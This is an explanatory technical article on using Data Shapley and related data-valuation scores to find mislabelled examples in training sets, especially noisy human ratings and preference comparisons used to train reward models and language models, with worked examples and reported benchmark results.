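# Data Shapley for finding mislabelled training examples and cleaning noisy human ratings and preferences

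## Label errors in human ratings and preference comparisons

Data Shapley scores each example in a training set by its average effect on a model's measured performance, taken over all the smaller training sets to which it could be added. Examples with wrong labels tend to score low, so developers can use the scores to decide which labels to recheck, correct, give less weight or remove. They could try this in the last stage of training a language model, which relies largely on human opinion. People rate a chatbot's answers or pick the better of two, and the model learns from their choices. Those choices contain mistakes, habits and honest disagreements that can't be told apart from the data.

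In supervised training, a developer gathers examples that each pair an input with a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give. An example might be a photograph labelled "cat", or a chatbot reply with a score of four out of five. The model predicts an answer for each input, and a formula called the loss measures how far the prediction is from the label. The loss is close to zero when the two match and large when the model assigned a high probability to a different answer. Training reduces the loss through many small adjustments to the model's parameters. A big enough model can memorise its training examples, including the wrong labels, so a low training loss is only weak evidence that the model will do well on new examples. Developers therefore measure performance on a held-out set of examples not used in training.

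### What a doubtful label can be

Label noise usually means labels that differ from those a stated standard would give. In human feedback, a label can look wrong for several reasons, not all of which call for correction.

Raters sometimes slip, by clicking the wrong side or reading only one of the answers. In one comparison from Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of crowd workers' choices between two chatbot replies, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. One reply is a paragraph about splitting up the material, reviewing it regularly and resting. The other is "That's a tough one." The dataset lists the second reply as better. Nobody can know why, but Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, reasonably give it as an example of an incorrect preference. Such slips favour either side at random, and a few more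 raters would outvote them.

Adding more raters does not correct a systematic bias, because the raters share it. The standard example is length bias, which *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines as a tendency to prefer longer responses as more informative or helpful, regardless of the quality of their content. Experts may have this bias too. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising attorneys compared legal documents that a language model had written at different levels of quality, and picked the better document in 70.3% of 300 comparisons. When the researchers regenerated the weaker document to be longer than the better one, the same attorneys picked the better document only 43.7% of the time. Some of that drop may be legitimate, since a longer memo can contain more useful analysis.

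The size of the length effect in ordinary chat data is less settled. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes it as consistent but modest. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people rated responses from 21 language models on a scale of 1 to 100. Among twelve measured features of a response, length had the strongest association with the rating, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. Training on human preferences may also amplify a slight length skew already in the data, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers published evidence of this.

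When two replies are nearly tied, the label is close to a coin toss, and a second rater who reverses it has not found an error. In another HH comparison, a user wants help setting up a running routine, and the two replies are "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports on ten people who judged the same pairs of responses again after three days. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time where they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% of the time where they had called it "slightly better". The sample was only 75 comparisons, but *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern among 404 people choosing which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated case 6 to 20% of the time,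 more often on the cases they found hard.

Finally, people want different things. Chen and colleagues searched PRISM participants' written comments and detected requests for longer or more detailed answers from 24% of them and for shorter ones from 7%. Both shares are probably too low, since the search rules missed about four requests in five. People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. When such a person marks down a long, correct answer, the rating reflects a real preference. This makes length bias hard to clean up, because choosing the longer answer can reflect bias in one rater and a considered preference in another. Whether such disagreement counts as error depends on the standard used, as discussed in the section on reference labels.

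### How the labels reach the model

Developers usually train a language model on human feedback after pretraining it on a very large text corpus and fine-tuning it on examples of good answers. The feedback consists of ratings, which score one response or conversation on a fixed scale, or preference comparisons, which record which of two responses to a prompt the rater preferred. Developers often turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated response as the preferred one, and this step can introduce errors even when no rater makes a mistake. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and the bug was found only when someone inspected the data by hand, months after release.

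Training on comparisons nearly always goes through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a score r, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the recorded choice:

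loss = −log P(recorded choice)

A reward model is a language model with an extra output layer that produces the score r for a prompt and a response. Developers train it by lowering this loss over many comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train the main language model to generate responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

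Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same loss to the language model, without a separate reward model. It scores a response as β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability of the response under the model being trained, π_ref is its probability under the starting model, and β is a constant that the developer sets.

Suppose a model currently scores A one point above B, so that r_A − r_B = 1. If the label correctly records that the rater preferred A, the probability of the recorded choice is 0.73 and the loss is about 0.31. If the label is flipped, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31, higher by exactly the difference in scores. The slope of the loss with respect to that difference has size 1 − P(recorded choice). It is 0.27 for the correct label, which widens the gap between A and B in training, and 0.73 for the flipped label, which narrows it. At a difference of 5 points,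 the slopes are 0.007 and 0.993. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the comparisons where the model's scores most strongly contradict the label get the largest weight in training, and that mislabelled comparisons are often among them. A high loss therefore suggests a bad label, though a correct label on a hard comparison also produces one.

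### How often raters agree

Two crowd workers agree on 60 to 70% of comparisons, according to the figure that papers repeat most. Wang, Zheng and colleagues take it from OpenAI and Anthropic papers of 2020 and 2022, when raters were judging much weaker models.

Agreement rates in recent studies are not much better. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, had experts with at least a master's degree compare 5,651 pairs of long research reports, three experts to a pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs. The researchers had kept only the two best reports for each question, so the choices were close. Agreement also varied with the subject. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.35 for the arts, about what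 one would expect if part of the disagreement is taste. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement near 80% on 300 pairs, with ties allowed. *SocialArena* (2026) gave three annotators four answer options, and all three chose the same one on 39% of items, compared with 6% for random guessing. At the low end, Wu asked 50 people to redo comparisons from the HH dataset, and they matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

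Agreement figures like these do not reliably show how often raters are wrong. If every comparison had one right answer and the experts made mistakes independently, 71.4% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 17% of the time. Neither condition holds. Differences of taste lower agreement without anybody being wrong, and a shared bias raises agreement on wrong answers. Even a majority vote depends on who is voting. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that dropping only the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgment of harm for nearly one prompt in five.

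Asking the original rater to confirm a choice is also a weak safeguard. In the same experiment, Wu sometimes showed people the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and some wrote reasons that fitted only the response they had rejected.

### What wrong labels do to a trained model

To measure the effect of label errors, researchers need to know which labels are wrong, so they usually add the errors themselves. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, treated the scores of a large reward model as the truth, corrupted between 5 and 50% of the resulting comparisons, and trained a small language model on them with DPO. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the trained model's output beat that of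 the same model before preference training. When less than 30% of labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Preference training still helped at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels carry no information.

Gao and colleagues tested three kinds of error in preference labels: flips spread uniformly across comparisons, flips concentrated on near-ties, and the mistakes of an imprecise scorer. At equal error rates, all three did similar damage. None of them reproduces a bias that raters share, such as favouring longer responses.

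That work used an older-generation model with 770 million parameters. In 2026, Wang, Liu and colleagues repeated the exercise with the three-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B and the real HH labels. With GPT-5 as judge, plain DPO had a win rate of 85.4% on the original labels, 80.4% after the researchers flipped 20% of them, and 69.8% after they flipped 40%. On summaries of Reddit posts, the corresponding win rates were 72.2%, 64.6% and 56.1%. The original labels already contained errors. If a quarter of them were wrong, flipping 20% at random would bring the total to 35%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%, so the steepening decline fits the earlier curve fairly well.

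Models tolerate this much noise because uniform flips shrink the differences between scores without reversing them. When 20% of labels are flipped, the best a reward model can do on a clear comparison is to give the better response a probability of 0.8 instead of 1, which still ranks the pair correctly. This also makes the damage hard to see. When Wu flipped 10% of the HH labels, the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred response fell by only 0.9 percentage points. For a model with 86 million parameters, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses had halved by the time 16% of labels were wrong, compared with 33% for a model with two billion. Scores also became more closely related to response length as the noise increased, so random errors can contribute to a systematic bias.

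A developer can reduce the harm from randomly flipped labels without finding any of them. Wang, Liu and colleagues changed the DPO loss to give little weight to comparisons where the model strongly disagrees with the label. When they flipped 40% of the labels in the HH dataset, the win rate fell only from 90.8% to 85.6%. But their derivation assumes that every comparison is more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly. That assumption fails when a common habit leads most raters to choose the worse answer.

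The harm also depends heavily on which labels are wrong. When Wu flipped 30% of the labels, flipping the comparisons with the widest gap in scores left most of the reward signal intact, while flipping those with the narrowest gap nearly destroyed it. The loss on a single comparison suggests the opposite, since a flipped label produces the largest gradient where the gap is wide. The harm from one label evidently depends on the rest of the training set. Wang, Zheng and colleagues sorted the HH comparisons by how strongly ten reward models agreed with the recorded label. A new reward model trained only on the bottom fifth did worse than chance on held-out data, and one trained only on the next fifth did about as well as chance. Most of the remaining data helped. These results come from training on each group alone, and a group's effect within the full dataset may differ.

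Developers can rarely afford to check every label. Yang and colleagues valued the attorneys' time in their study at about $48,500 for some 3,000 judgments, or roughly $16 each. Crowd workers judging short chats cost far less, but the datasets are large. Gao and colleagues count 161,000 training comparisons in the Anthropic dialogue data. If a fifth of those labels are wrong and a developer can pay for a thousand rechecks, checking labels at random would find about 200 of the 32,000 errors, and correcting many of those 200 would make no difference to the model. The developer needs a way to rank labels by how much they harm the model before paying for rechecks.

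## The Shapley value of a training example

The Data Shapley value is one way to produce that ranking. To calculate it, a developer first fixes a training set D of n examples, a learning algorithm that turns any subset of D into a model, and a performance measure that scores the model on a reference set of trusted, held-out examples. The algorithm and the measure together define the utility function v, where v(S) is the measured performance of a model trained only on the subset S of D. For the empty subset, v(∅) is the performance without any training data, such as the 50% accuracy of guessing on a yes-or-no question.

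Adding example i to a subset S changes the utility by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), which is the example's marginal contribution to S. The Data Shapley value φ_i averages these contributions:

φ_i = (1/n) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out example i. |S| is the number of examples in S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of that size. For each size from 0 to n−1, the formula averages the change in performance from adding example i to all the subsets of that size. It then averages the n results with equal weight. The value is negative if adding the example lowers performance on average.

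We can also calculate Shapley values by adding the training examples one at a time in a random order, retraining the model after each addition and recording how much its performance changes. An example's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over all possible orders. Each example is equally likely to be in any position, so every subset size gets the same weight.

### Three examples, one mislabelled

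Suppose a training set for a yes-or-no question has two correctly labelled examples, a and b, and one mislabelled example, c. Accuracy on the reference set is 0.5 with no training data, 0.7 with a or b alone, and 0.4 with c alone, which is worse than guessing. Accuracy is 0.8 with a and b together, 0.6 with c and either a or b, and 0.8 with all three.

| Examples already in the subset | Change from adding a | Change from adding c |
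|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 |
| One | to b: 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1; to c: 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2; average 0.15 | to a: 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1; to b: 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1; average −0.1 |
| Two | 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.8 = 0 |
| Average of the three rows | 0.183 | −0.067 |

By symmetry, b also has a value of 0.183. The three values add up to 0.3, the gain in accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8. The mislabelled example has the only negative value, even though adding it doesn't lower accuracy when a and b are both present.

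### From sharing payoffs to valuing data

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as a player's expected payoff in a cooperative game (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*). Such a game specifies how much every group of players can earn together, and the problem is how to divide the earnings of the whole group. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) illustrates the value with traders who each own one glove. A matched pair sells for a dollar, and a single glove is worthless. If two traders have right gloves and a third has the only left glove, the left glove's owner gets 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Either of those two could leave without reducing the group's earnings, but both still get something because each is sometimes the one who completes the pair.

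In 2019 two groups of researchers applied the idea to machine learning, treating training examples as the players and model performance as the earnings. Both were interested in payment for data. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, needed a way to split the money in a system they were building with a large US hospital, where patients would submit medical records and analysts would pay to train models on them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, introduced the name Data Shapley and also tried the method on mislabelled examples.

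The reason to use this formula is that it is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms. An example that never changes the performance of any subset must have a value of zero. Two examples that make the same contribution to every subset must have equal values (symmetry). If the performance measure is the sum of two others, each example's value must be the sum of its values under those two (additivity). The values of all the examples must add up to the total gain from training, v(D) − v(∅) (efficiency). Shapley proved in 1953 that the formula is unique for games in which two separate groups always achieve at least as much together as the sum of what they achieve apart. Training data often breaks that rule. For example, a and b each add 0.2 to accuracy alone, but only 0.3 together. Dubey's *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1975) extended the result to all games, including those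 in which a player lowers a group's total.

For finding label errors, the zero condition is useful because it gives a score of zero to an example that never changes the model's performance, and a negative score indicates harm on average. Symmetry ensures that two copies of the same bad comparison get the same score. Since accuracy on a reference set is an average over the reference examples, additivity lets a developer break a low value down and see which of those examples the suspect label makes the model get wrong.

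Efficiency guarantees that the shares add up to exactly the sum available, which matters when dividing revenue. It doesn't help find errors, because only the order of the values matters for that. But efficiency is what distinguishes the Shapley value from simpler scores that also satisfy the other three conditions. Ghorbani and Zou were therefore wrong to state that those three conditions determine the formula up to a constant factor. A developer who wants to find bad labels has no axiomatic reason to prefer the Shapley value, and has to judge it by how well it works.

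### Leave-one-out and influence functions

The simplest alternative is the leave-one-out value, v(D) − v(D∖{i}), the performance lost when a developer removes example i from the full training set and retrains. It satisfies the zero, symmetry and additivity conditions and takes only n + 1 training runs. In the three-example set, a and b each have a leave-one-out value of 0.2, and c has a value of 0 because a and b together outvote it. Judging by this value alone, a developer would conclude that c is useless but would have no reason to suspect its label.

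With only three examples, c still comes last. In a training set of thousands, c would be much harder to spot, because most correct examples also have a leave-one-out value near zero when others like them remain. The Shapley value also includes an example's effect in smaller subsets, where there are fewer correct examples to offset a wrong one. Ghorbani and Zou mislabelled 10 or 20% of the examples in three datasets, then inspected the training examples in order from the lowest value. Data Shapley found the errors with the fewest inspections in each dataset. Leave-one-out did reasonably well with logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. With the other two models, one of them a small neural network, it did about as well as inspecting examples at random.

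Influence functions use gradients to estimate how slightly changing one example's weight would change a trained model's loss, without retraining. *Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) treats them as an approximation to leave-one-out. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (2026) separates methods that model an example's effect on the course of training from those that average its contributions over subsets. Influence functions need far less computation than Shapley values, so the later section on gradient-based scores returns to them. But they describe small changes around a single trained model, usually one trained on all the data. If correct examples in that data already compensate for a bad label, its influence may be small too.

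### Changing the weights

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value are both semivalues, meaning weighted averages of marginal contributions in which the weights depend only on subset size. Write Δ_k for the average change from adding the example to subsets of size k. Then every semivalue has the form

φ_i = p_0 Δ_0 + p_1 Δ_1 + … + p_(n−1) Δ_(n−1)

where the weights p are at least zero and add up to one. The Shapley value gives each size a weight of 1/n, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on size n−1. According to a theorem that Kwon and Zou take from game theory, the semivalues are exactly the scores that satisfy the Shapley axioms other than efficiency.

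Kwon and Zou argue that weighting all subset sizes equally is a poor choice for finding errors. Adding one example greatly changes a model trained on ten others but hardly changes one trained on ten thousand. As subsets grow, an example's average contribution shrinks, and a larger part of it tends to depend on which other examples the developer happened to collect. In one test, they flipped 10% of the labels in training sets of 200 examples. Mislabelled examples had clearly lower marginal contributions than correct ones when the subsets were small, but above about 150 examples the confidence bands for the two groups overlapped in every dataset shown. The Shapley value gives a quarter of its weight to these large subsets, which contribute mostly noise.

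Beta Shapley lets the developer shift the weight. It has two parameters, α and β, and the weight on subsets of size k is

p_k = C(n−1, k) × B(k + β, n − 1 − k + α) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function from probability theory. Setting both parameters to 1 gives the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α moves weight towards small subsets, and raising β moves it towards leave-one-out. With 200 examples, the average subset size under Beta(16,1) is about 12, compared with about 100 for Data Shapley.

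*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2023) addresses a different kind of noise, which comes from random choices in neural network training. Because of these choices, such as the order of the examples, two runs on the same subset can give different accuracies. Wang and Jia computed values for 20 photographs, five of them mislabelled, in five runs that differed only in this randomness. They compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for the Shapley value, so neither method ranked the photographs consistently across runs.

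Their remedy is a measure of voting power that John Banzhaf proposed in the 1960s. It gives every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight:

φ_i = (1/2^(n−1)) Σ_S [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The Shapley formula gives the single subset containing all the other examples 1/n of the weight, as much as all the half-sized subsets put together. If the training run on that subset goes badly, there are no other subsets of the same size to average out the error. Data Banzhaf spreads the weight evenly over a huge number of subsets, most of which contain about half the data. With Data Banzhaf, the average correlation between runs on the same photographs rose to 0.856.

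The three-example set shows how the choice of weights changes the scores:

| Score | Weights on sizes 0, 1 and 2 | Value of a and of b | Value of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 0.200 | 0 |
| Data Shapley | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.183 | −0.067 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.889, 0.105, 0.007 | 0.195 | −0.099 |
| Data Banzhaf | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.075 |

The Data Banzhaf values add up to 0.275 instead of 0.3, which would matter only if someone were paying for the data.

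### The safety margin

Wang and Jia also prove that Data Banzhaf has the largest safety margin of any semivalue against errors in the utility scores. The safety margin is the smallest total error that could reverse the order of two examples' values, where the total is the square root of the sum of squared errors over all subsets. Suppose that, at every subset size, adding the better example gives an average utility at least τ higher than adding the other. With n training examples, the margin is then τ for leave-one-out and τ × 2^(n/2 − 1) for Data Banzhaf, with the Shapley value in between. With 20 examples, it is about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for Data Banzhaf.

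These figures make the practical difference look larger than it is. Twenty examples have about a million subsets, and an error with a Euclidean norm of 512τ, spread evenly over them, is τ/2 in each. If every utility score is off by less than τ/2, any semivalue will keep the two examples in the right order. Data Banzhaf has the advantage when large errors fall on the few subsets that other semivalues weight heavily. Its guarantee is for the worst case, as Wang and Jia acknowledge, and ordinary training noise may be less damaging. The guarantee also requires a gap of at least τ at every subset size, which is demanding because Kwon and Zou found little difference between correct and mislabelled examples in large subsets.

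### How well the variants find wrong labels

Both pairs of researchers tested detection by flipping 10% of the labels in standard classification datasets. They reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled examples that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. Kwon and Zou used logistic regression on 15 datasets and separated low values from the rest with a clustering rule. Wang and Jia used neural networks on 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-valued 10% of examples. They could compute Beta Shapley on only nine of the 13, because its weights became numerically unstable with 1,000 examples or more.

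| Score | Mean F1, logistic regression, 15 datasets | Mean F1, neural networks, nine datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | 0.458 | 0.376 |
| Beta(4,1) | 0.451 | 0.424 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 | 0.443 |
| Data Banzhaf | not tested | 0.389 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 | 0.115 |

Leave-one-out did badly in both studies. For comparison, flagging every example as an error would have scored 0.18 in Kwon and Zou's test, and flagging a random tenth of the examples would have scored about 0.10 in Wang and Jia's.

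The evidence doesn't favour any one of the other scores. With logistic regression, giving more weight to small subsets helped up to a point, but a score that used only subsets of one other example averaged 0.442, partly because training often failed on so little data. With neural networks, Data Shapley did best of the four on average and Beta(16,1) did worst. Data Banzhaf, which Wang and Jia describe as the best overall, beat Data Shapley on eight of the 13 datasets and tied on one, but its four losses were large enough to make its mean over all 13 slightly lower, at 0.329 against 0.348. It was ahead on all four of the larger datasets, which included the three image collections, though its scores there were only 0.16 to 0.22.

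Kwon and Zou also tested an existing error detector that uses the model's uncertainty about each label rather than subsets of the data. It averaged 0.42, slightly better than Data Shapley and somewhat worse than Beta(16,1). Real errors were harder to find than flipped labels. On pairs of easily confused classes from the CIFAR-100 image dataset, such as oak and maple trees, Beta(16,1) had the best score among the data values, but that score was 0.225, less than half its average on flipped labels.

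The emphasis on small subsets may not suit human feedback on language models. A logistic regression can learn something from a dozen examples, but a reward model trained on a dozen comparisons may learn next to nothing. If so, the marginal contributions at that size would be noise. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) similarly notes that large language models may need thousands of examples before they produce meaningful output.

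### The same example in a different setting

An example's Data Shapley value depends on the rest of the training set, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Changing any of these can change the value even if the example's label stays the same.

An example's Shapley value depends on the other examples in the training set, even when those examples are noise. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for $k$-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) reports a test with a classifier that labels each input from the most similar training examples. Adding noise data to the training set cut the total Shapley value of the original examples by more than 25%, while their Banzhaf values stayed the same. A developer who merges two feedback datasets should therefore recompute the Shapley values instead of comparing scores from before the merge.

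The choice of performance measure can partly reverse Data Shapley's ranking of training examples. *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation* (Tamine, Vono and colleagues, 2025) compares Data Shapley values computed under accuracy and F1, two common measures of a classifier's performance. On a breast cancer dataset, the two rankings were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.95. On a credit dataset, the correlation was −0.47, so examples that ranked high under one measure tended to rank low under the other. Data Banzhaf was more stable than Data Shapley on seven of the eight datasets, but less stable on the eighth.

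Tamine and colleagues also consider a developer who wants a language model to be both helpful and harmless. By additivity, an example's value under a weighted average of two measures is the same weighted average of its two separate values. A comparison worth 0.02 for helpfulness and −0.01 for harmlessness therefore has a positive value if the two count equally and a negative one if helpfulness gets a quarter of the weight, even though the rater's choice is the same.

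Technical choices that seem minor also affect the values. Many algorithms are undefined on very small subsets, so the developer has to decide what utility to assign to them. One widely used software package ignores subsets of fewer than five examples by default. Diehl and Wilson varied defensible choices of this kind and found that, for 2 to 5% of all examples, the choice determined whether a filter that drops the lowest-valued 10% would remove them. Data Banzhaf, which gives small subsets little weight, was much less sensitive than Data Shapley to how they are treated, but about as sensitive to the choice of performance measure.

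An example with a correct label can also have a negative value. Ghorbani and Zou valued face photographs, only 21% of which showed women, by how much each helped a model recognise gender on a reference set balanced by sex and skin colour. Every photograph with a negative value showed a man. Removing those photographs and giving more weight to the most valuable ones raised accuracy from 84.1% to 91.5%. But a developer who had sent the removed photographs for relabelling would probably have found few mistakes.

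## Finding mislabelled examples and removing, relabelling or down-weighting them

To find label errors with Data Shapley, a developer computes a value for every training example and checks the labels of the lowest-valued examples first. The developer then corrects, removes or down-weights the suspect examples and retrains the model. To measure the result, the developer needs a third dataset, separate from the training and reference sets. Examples get higher values for improving performance on the reference set, so accuracy there will overstate the benefit of cleaning.

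### Planted errors

The comparison with leave-one-out described earlier used three datasets in which Ghorbani and Zou had changed some labels themselves. The first had 3,000 messages, 600 of them with flipped labels, for training a spam filter with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from individual words. The second had 1,000 photographs of five kinds of flower, 100 of them mislabelled. For these, they trained only a new top layer on a fixed, pretrained image network, Inception-V3. The third had 1,000 pictures of clothing, also with 100 wrong labels, for training a small convolutional network to tell T-shirts and tops from shirts. Each reference set had 1,000 examples.

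Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections on all three, and leave-one-out clearly beat random inspection only on the flowers.

In the flower test, a daisy labelled as a sunflower had a value of −0.0048, and a rose labelled as a daisy had −0.0040. The 1,000 values add up to the gain in accuracy over guessing, which can't be much more than 0.8 with five classes, so the average value was at most about 0.0008. Each of the two mislabelled images therefore lowered accuracy by at least as much as five average images raised it.

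Ghorbani and Zou also removed examples from data without planted errors. They trained logistic regressions to predict who would later be diagnosed with breast cancer or skin cancer, each on 1,000 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Accuracy on a separate held-out set rose when they removed the lowest-valued patients first and fell when they removed the highest-valued first. Nobody checked the diagnoses, so the improvement doesn't show that the removed patients had wrong labels.

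### Real errors

*Data Valuation for Medical Imaging Using Shapley Value* (Tang, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2020) used 2,000 chest X-rays from a public dataset, with labels that software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. The researchers computed Data Shapley values for a logistic regression that detects pneumonia, then asked three radiologists to relabel the 100 lowest-valued images, the 100 highest-valued and 100 random ones. By majority vote, the original label was wrong for 65 of the lowest-valued images, 22 of the highest-valued and 20 of the random ones.

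Checking the lowest-valued images first therefore found errors about three times as fast as checking at random. The figure for the highest-valued images is harder to interpret, because all 100 were labelled "pneumonia", compared with only five of the random ones. It is fairer to compare only images labelled as free of pneumonia, where 52 of 87 labels were wrong in the lowest-valued group and 16 of 95 in the random group.

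All 22 mislabelled high-valued images showed some abnormality, and ten had the cloudy patches typical of pneumonia. Only 200 images in the training set had a pneumonia label, and Tang and colleagues suggest that these mislabelled images still helped the model recognise the disease. A developer who checks only the lowest-valued images won't find errors like these.

### Where to stop

A cutoff at zero would probably flag many correctly labelled X-rays, although a negative value means that the example does harm on average. Of the X-rays, 830 (41.5%) had negative values. If the random sample is representative, only about 400 labels in the training set were wrong, so even if all of those images had negative values, more than half of the images below zero would be correctly labelled.

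Another option is to split the values into two groups with a clustering algorithm and flag the examples in the lower group. This requires no guess about the error rate, but the algorithm will produce two groups even when all the labels are correct.

A developer can also flag a fixed share of the examples. If that share equals the true error rate, then precision (the share of flagged labels that are wrong) equals recall (the share of wrong labels that are flagged), and the F1 score is the same number. Rechecking a random sample first gives an estimate of the error rate. The developer can then check labels in batches, starting with the lowest-valued examples, and stop when a batch's error rate is no higher than the random sample's.

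### Choosing what to do with a suspect label

Suppose a developer flags 100 examples and 65 have wrong labels, as with the X-rays. An expert who rechecks them all will correct most of the 65 and leave most of the other 35 alone. Removing all 100 eliminates the errors but also loses 35 good examples. Flipping all 100 labels corrects 65 and spoils 35, so 35% of the group is still mislabelled, compared with about 20% of the whole dataset.

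Expert rechecking is the safest choice when there is a clear standard and the developer can afford it. It helps less when the experts share the raters' bias, as the attorneys in the earlier section did with longer documents.

Removal is fairly safe in a large dataset where many similar examples remain. It is riskier when the flagged examples come mostly from one kind of person. If most raters like long answers, removing the lowest-valued comparisons may discard the judgements of raters who prefer short ones. The next section covers a theorem about training sets of mixed quality from *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024).

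Flipping labels requires high precision in detecting errors, and it only works when a label has two options. This is true of preference comparisons, but a low value for a three-star rating doesn't indicate whether it should be two or four stars. When the two responses in a comparison are nearly tied, the flipped label is as arbitrary as the original. HERALD, a system for cleaning data from chatbot conversations, flips labels and is described in a later section.

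Down-weighting suits cases where the developer can't tell how many of the flagged labels are wrong. A weight of 0.3 reduces each flagged example's contribution to the training loss to 30% of what it was, so the model still learns something from the correct examples and is less affected by the wrong ones.

### Weighting examples by their values

Ghorbani and Zou used weights to adapt a model to data unlike its training set. They computed Data Shapley values on a reference set from the new setting, dropped every example with a negative value, and multiplied the loss of each remaining example by its relative value.

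Take five preference comparisons with values of 0.006, 0.003, 0.002, 0.001 and −0.004. The developer drops the last one and divides the others by their average, 0.003, to get weights of 2, 1, 0.67 and 0.33. The training loss becomes

loss = (2 L₁ + L₂ + 0.67 L₃ + 0.33 L₄) / 4

where L₁ to L₄ are the ordinary losses. The first comparison now counts six times as much as the fourth. Unequal weights also make the dataset effectively smaller. A standard formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 2.9 examples instead of four. A developer who is mainly worried about errors could keep a weight of 1 for every example with a positive value and reduce only the others.

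In one of Ghorbani and Zou's tests, the training set was 1,155 pictures of seven skin conditions from a Google image search, which they expected to include wrong labels and irrelevant pictures. The reference set was 400 images that specialists had taken and labelled. They measured accuracy on separate images from the new setting, here and in their other tests:

| Training data | New setting | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
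|---|---|---|---|
| Skin pictures from a web search | Specialists' skin images | 29.6% | 37.8% |
| Notes from a university veterinary hospital | Notes from a private practice | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Handwritten digits (USPS) | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Spam in email | Spam in text messages | 68.4% | 86.4% |

These gains are large, but they combine the effects of removal and weighting, so the contribution of the weights is unknown. The results also don't show whether a developer with 400 trusted examples would do better to train on them directly.

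### Low values without wrong labels

Examples that differ from the reference set can have low values even when their labels are right. Ghorbani and Zou calculated a single value for each of the 22 UK Biobank centres that had collected patient data. For predicting colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative value. They hypothesise that this was because of its patients' ages. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer overall, but in Nottingham the ages of diagnosed and healthy people didn't differ significantly. The training set had 3,180 people, or only about 145 per centre on average, so the missing age difference could be due to chance. Neither explanation involves wrong diagnoses, so rechecking them probably wouldn't have helped. A group of raters with unusual but sincere preferences could get a negative value in the same way.

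Rare examples can also score low when the model is too simple to use them. *Data Shapley Valuation for Efficient Batch Active Learning* (2021) describes a small cluster of correctly labelled points that got very low values because fitting them made a linear classifier worse on everything else. A more flexible model might have learned from them.

An example can have a low value because its input is poor, even if its label is correct. Ghorbani and Zou added random noise to 10% of a set of dog and fish photographs without changing the labels. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of those photographs. In human feedback, the equivalent might be a garbled prompt or a conversation cut off halfway.

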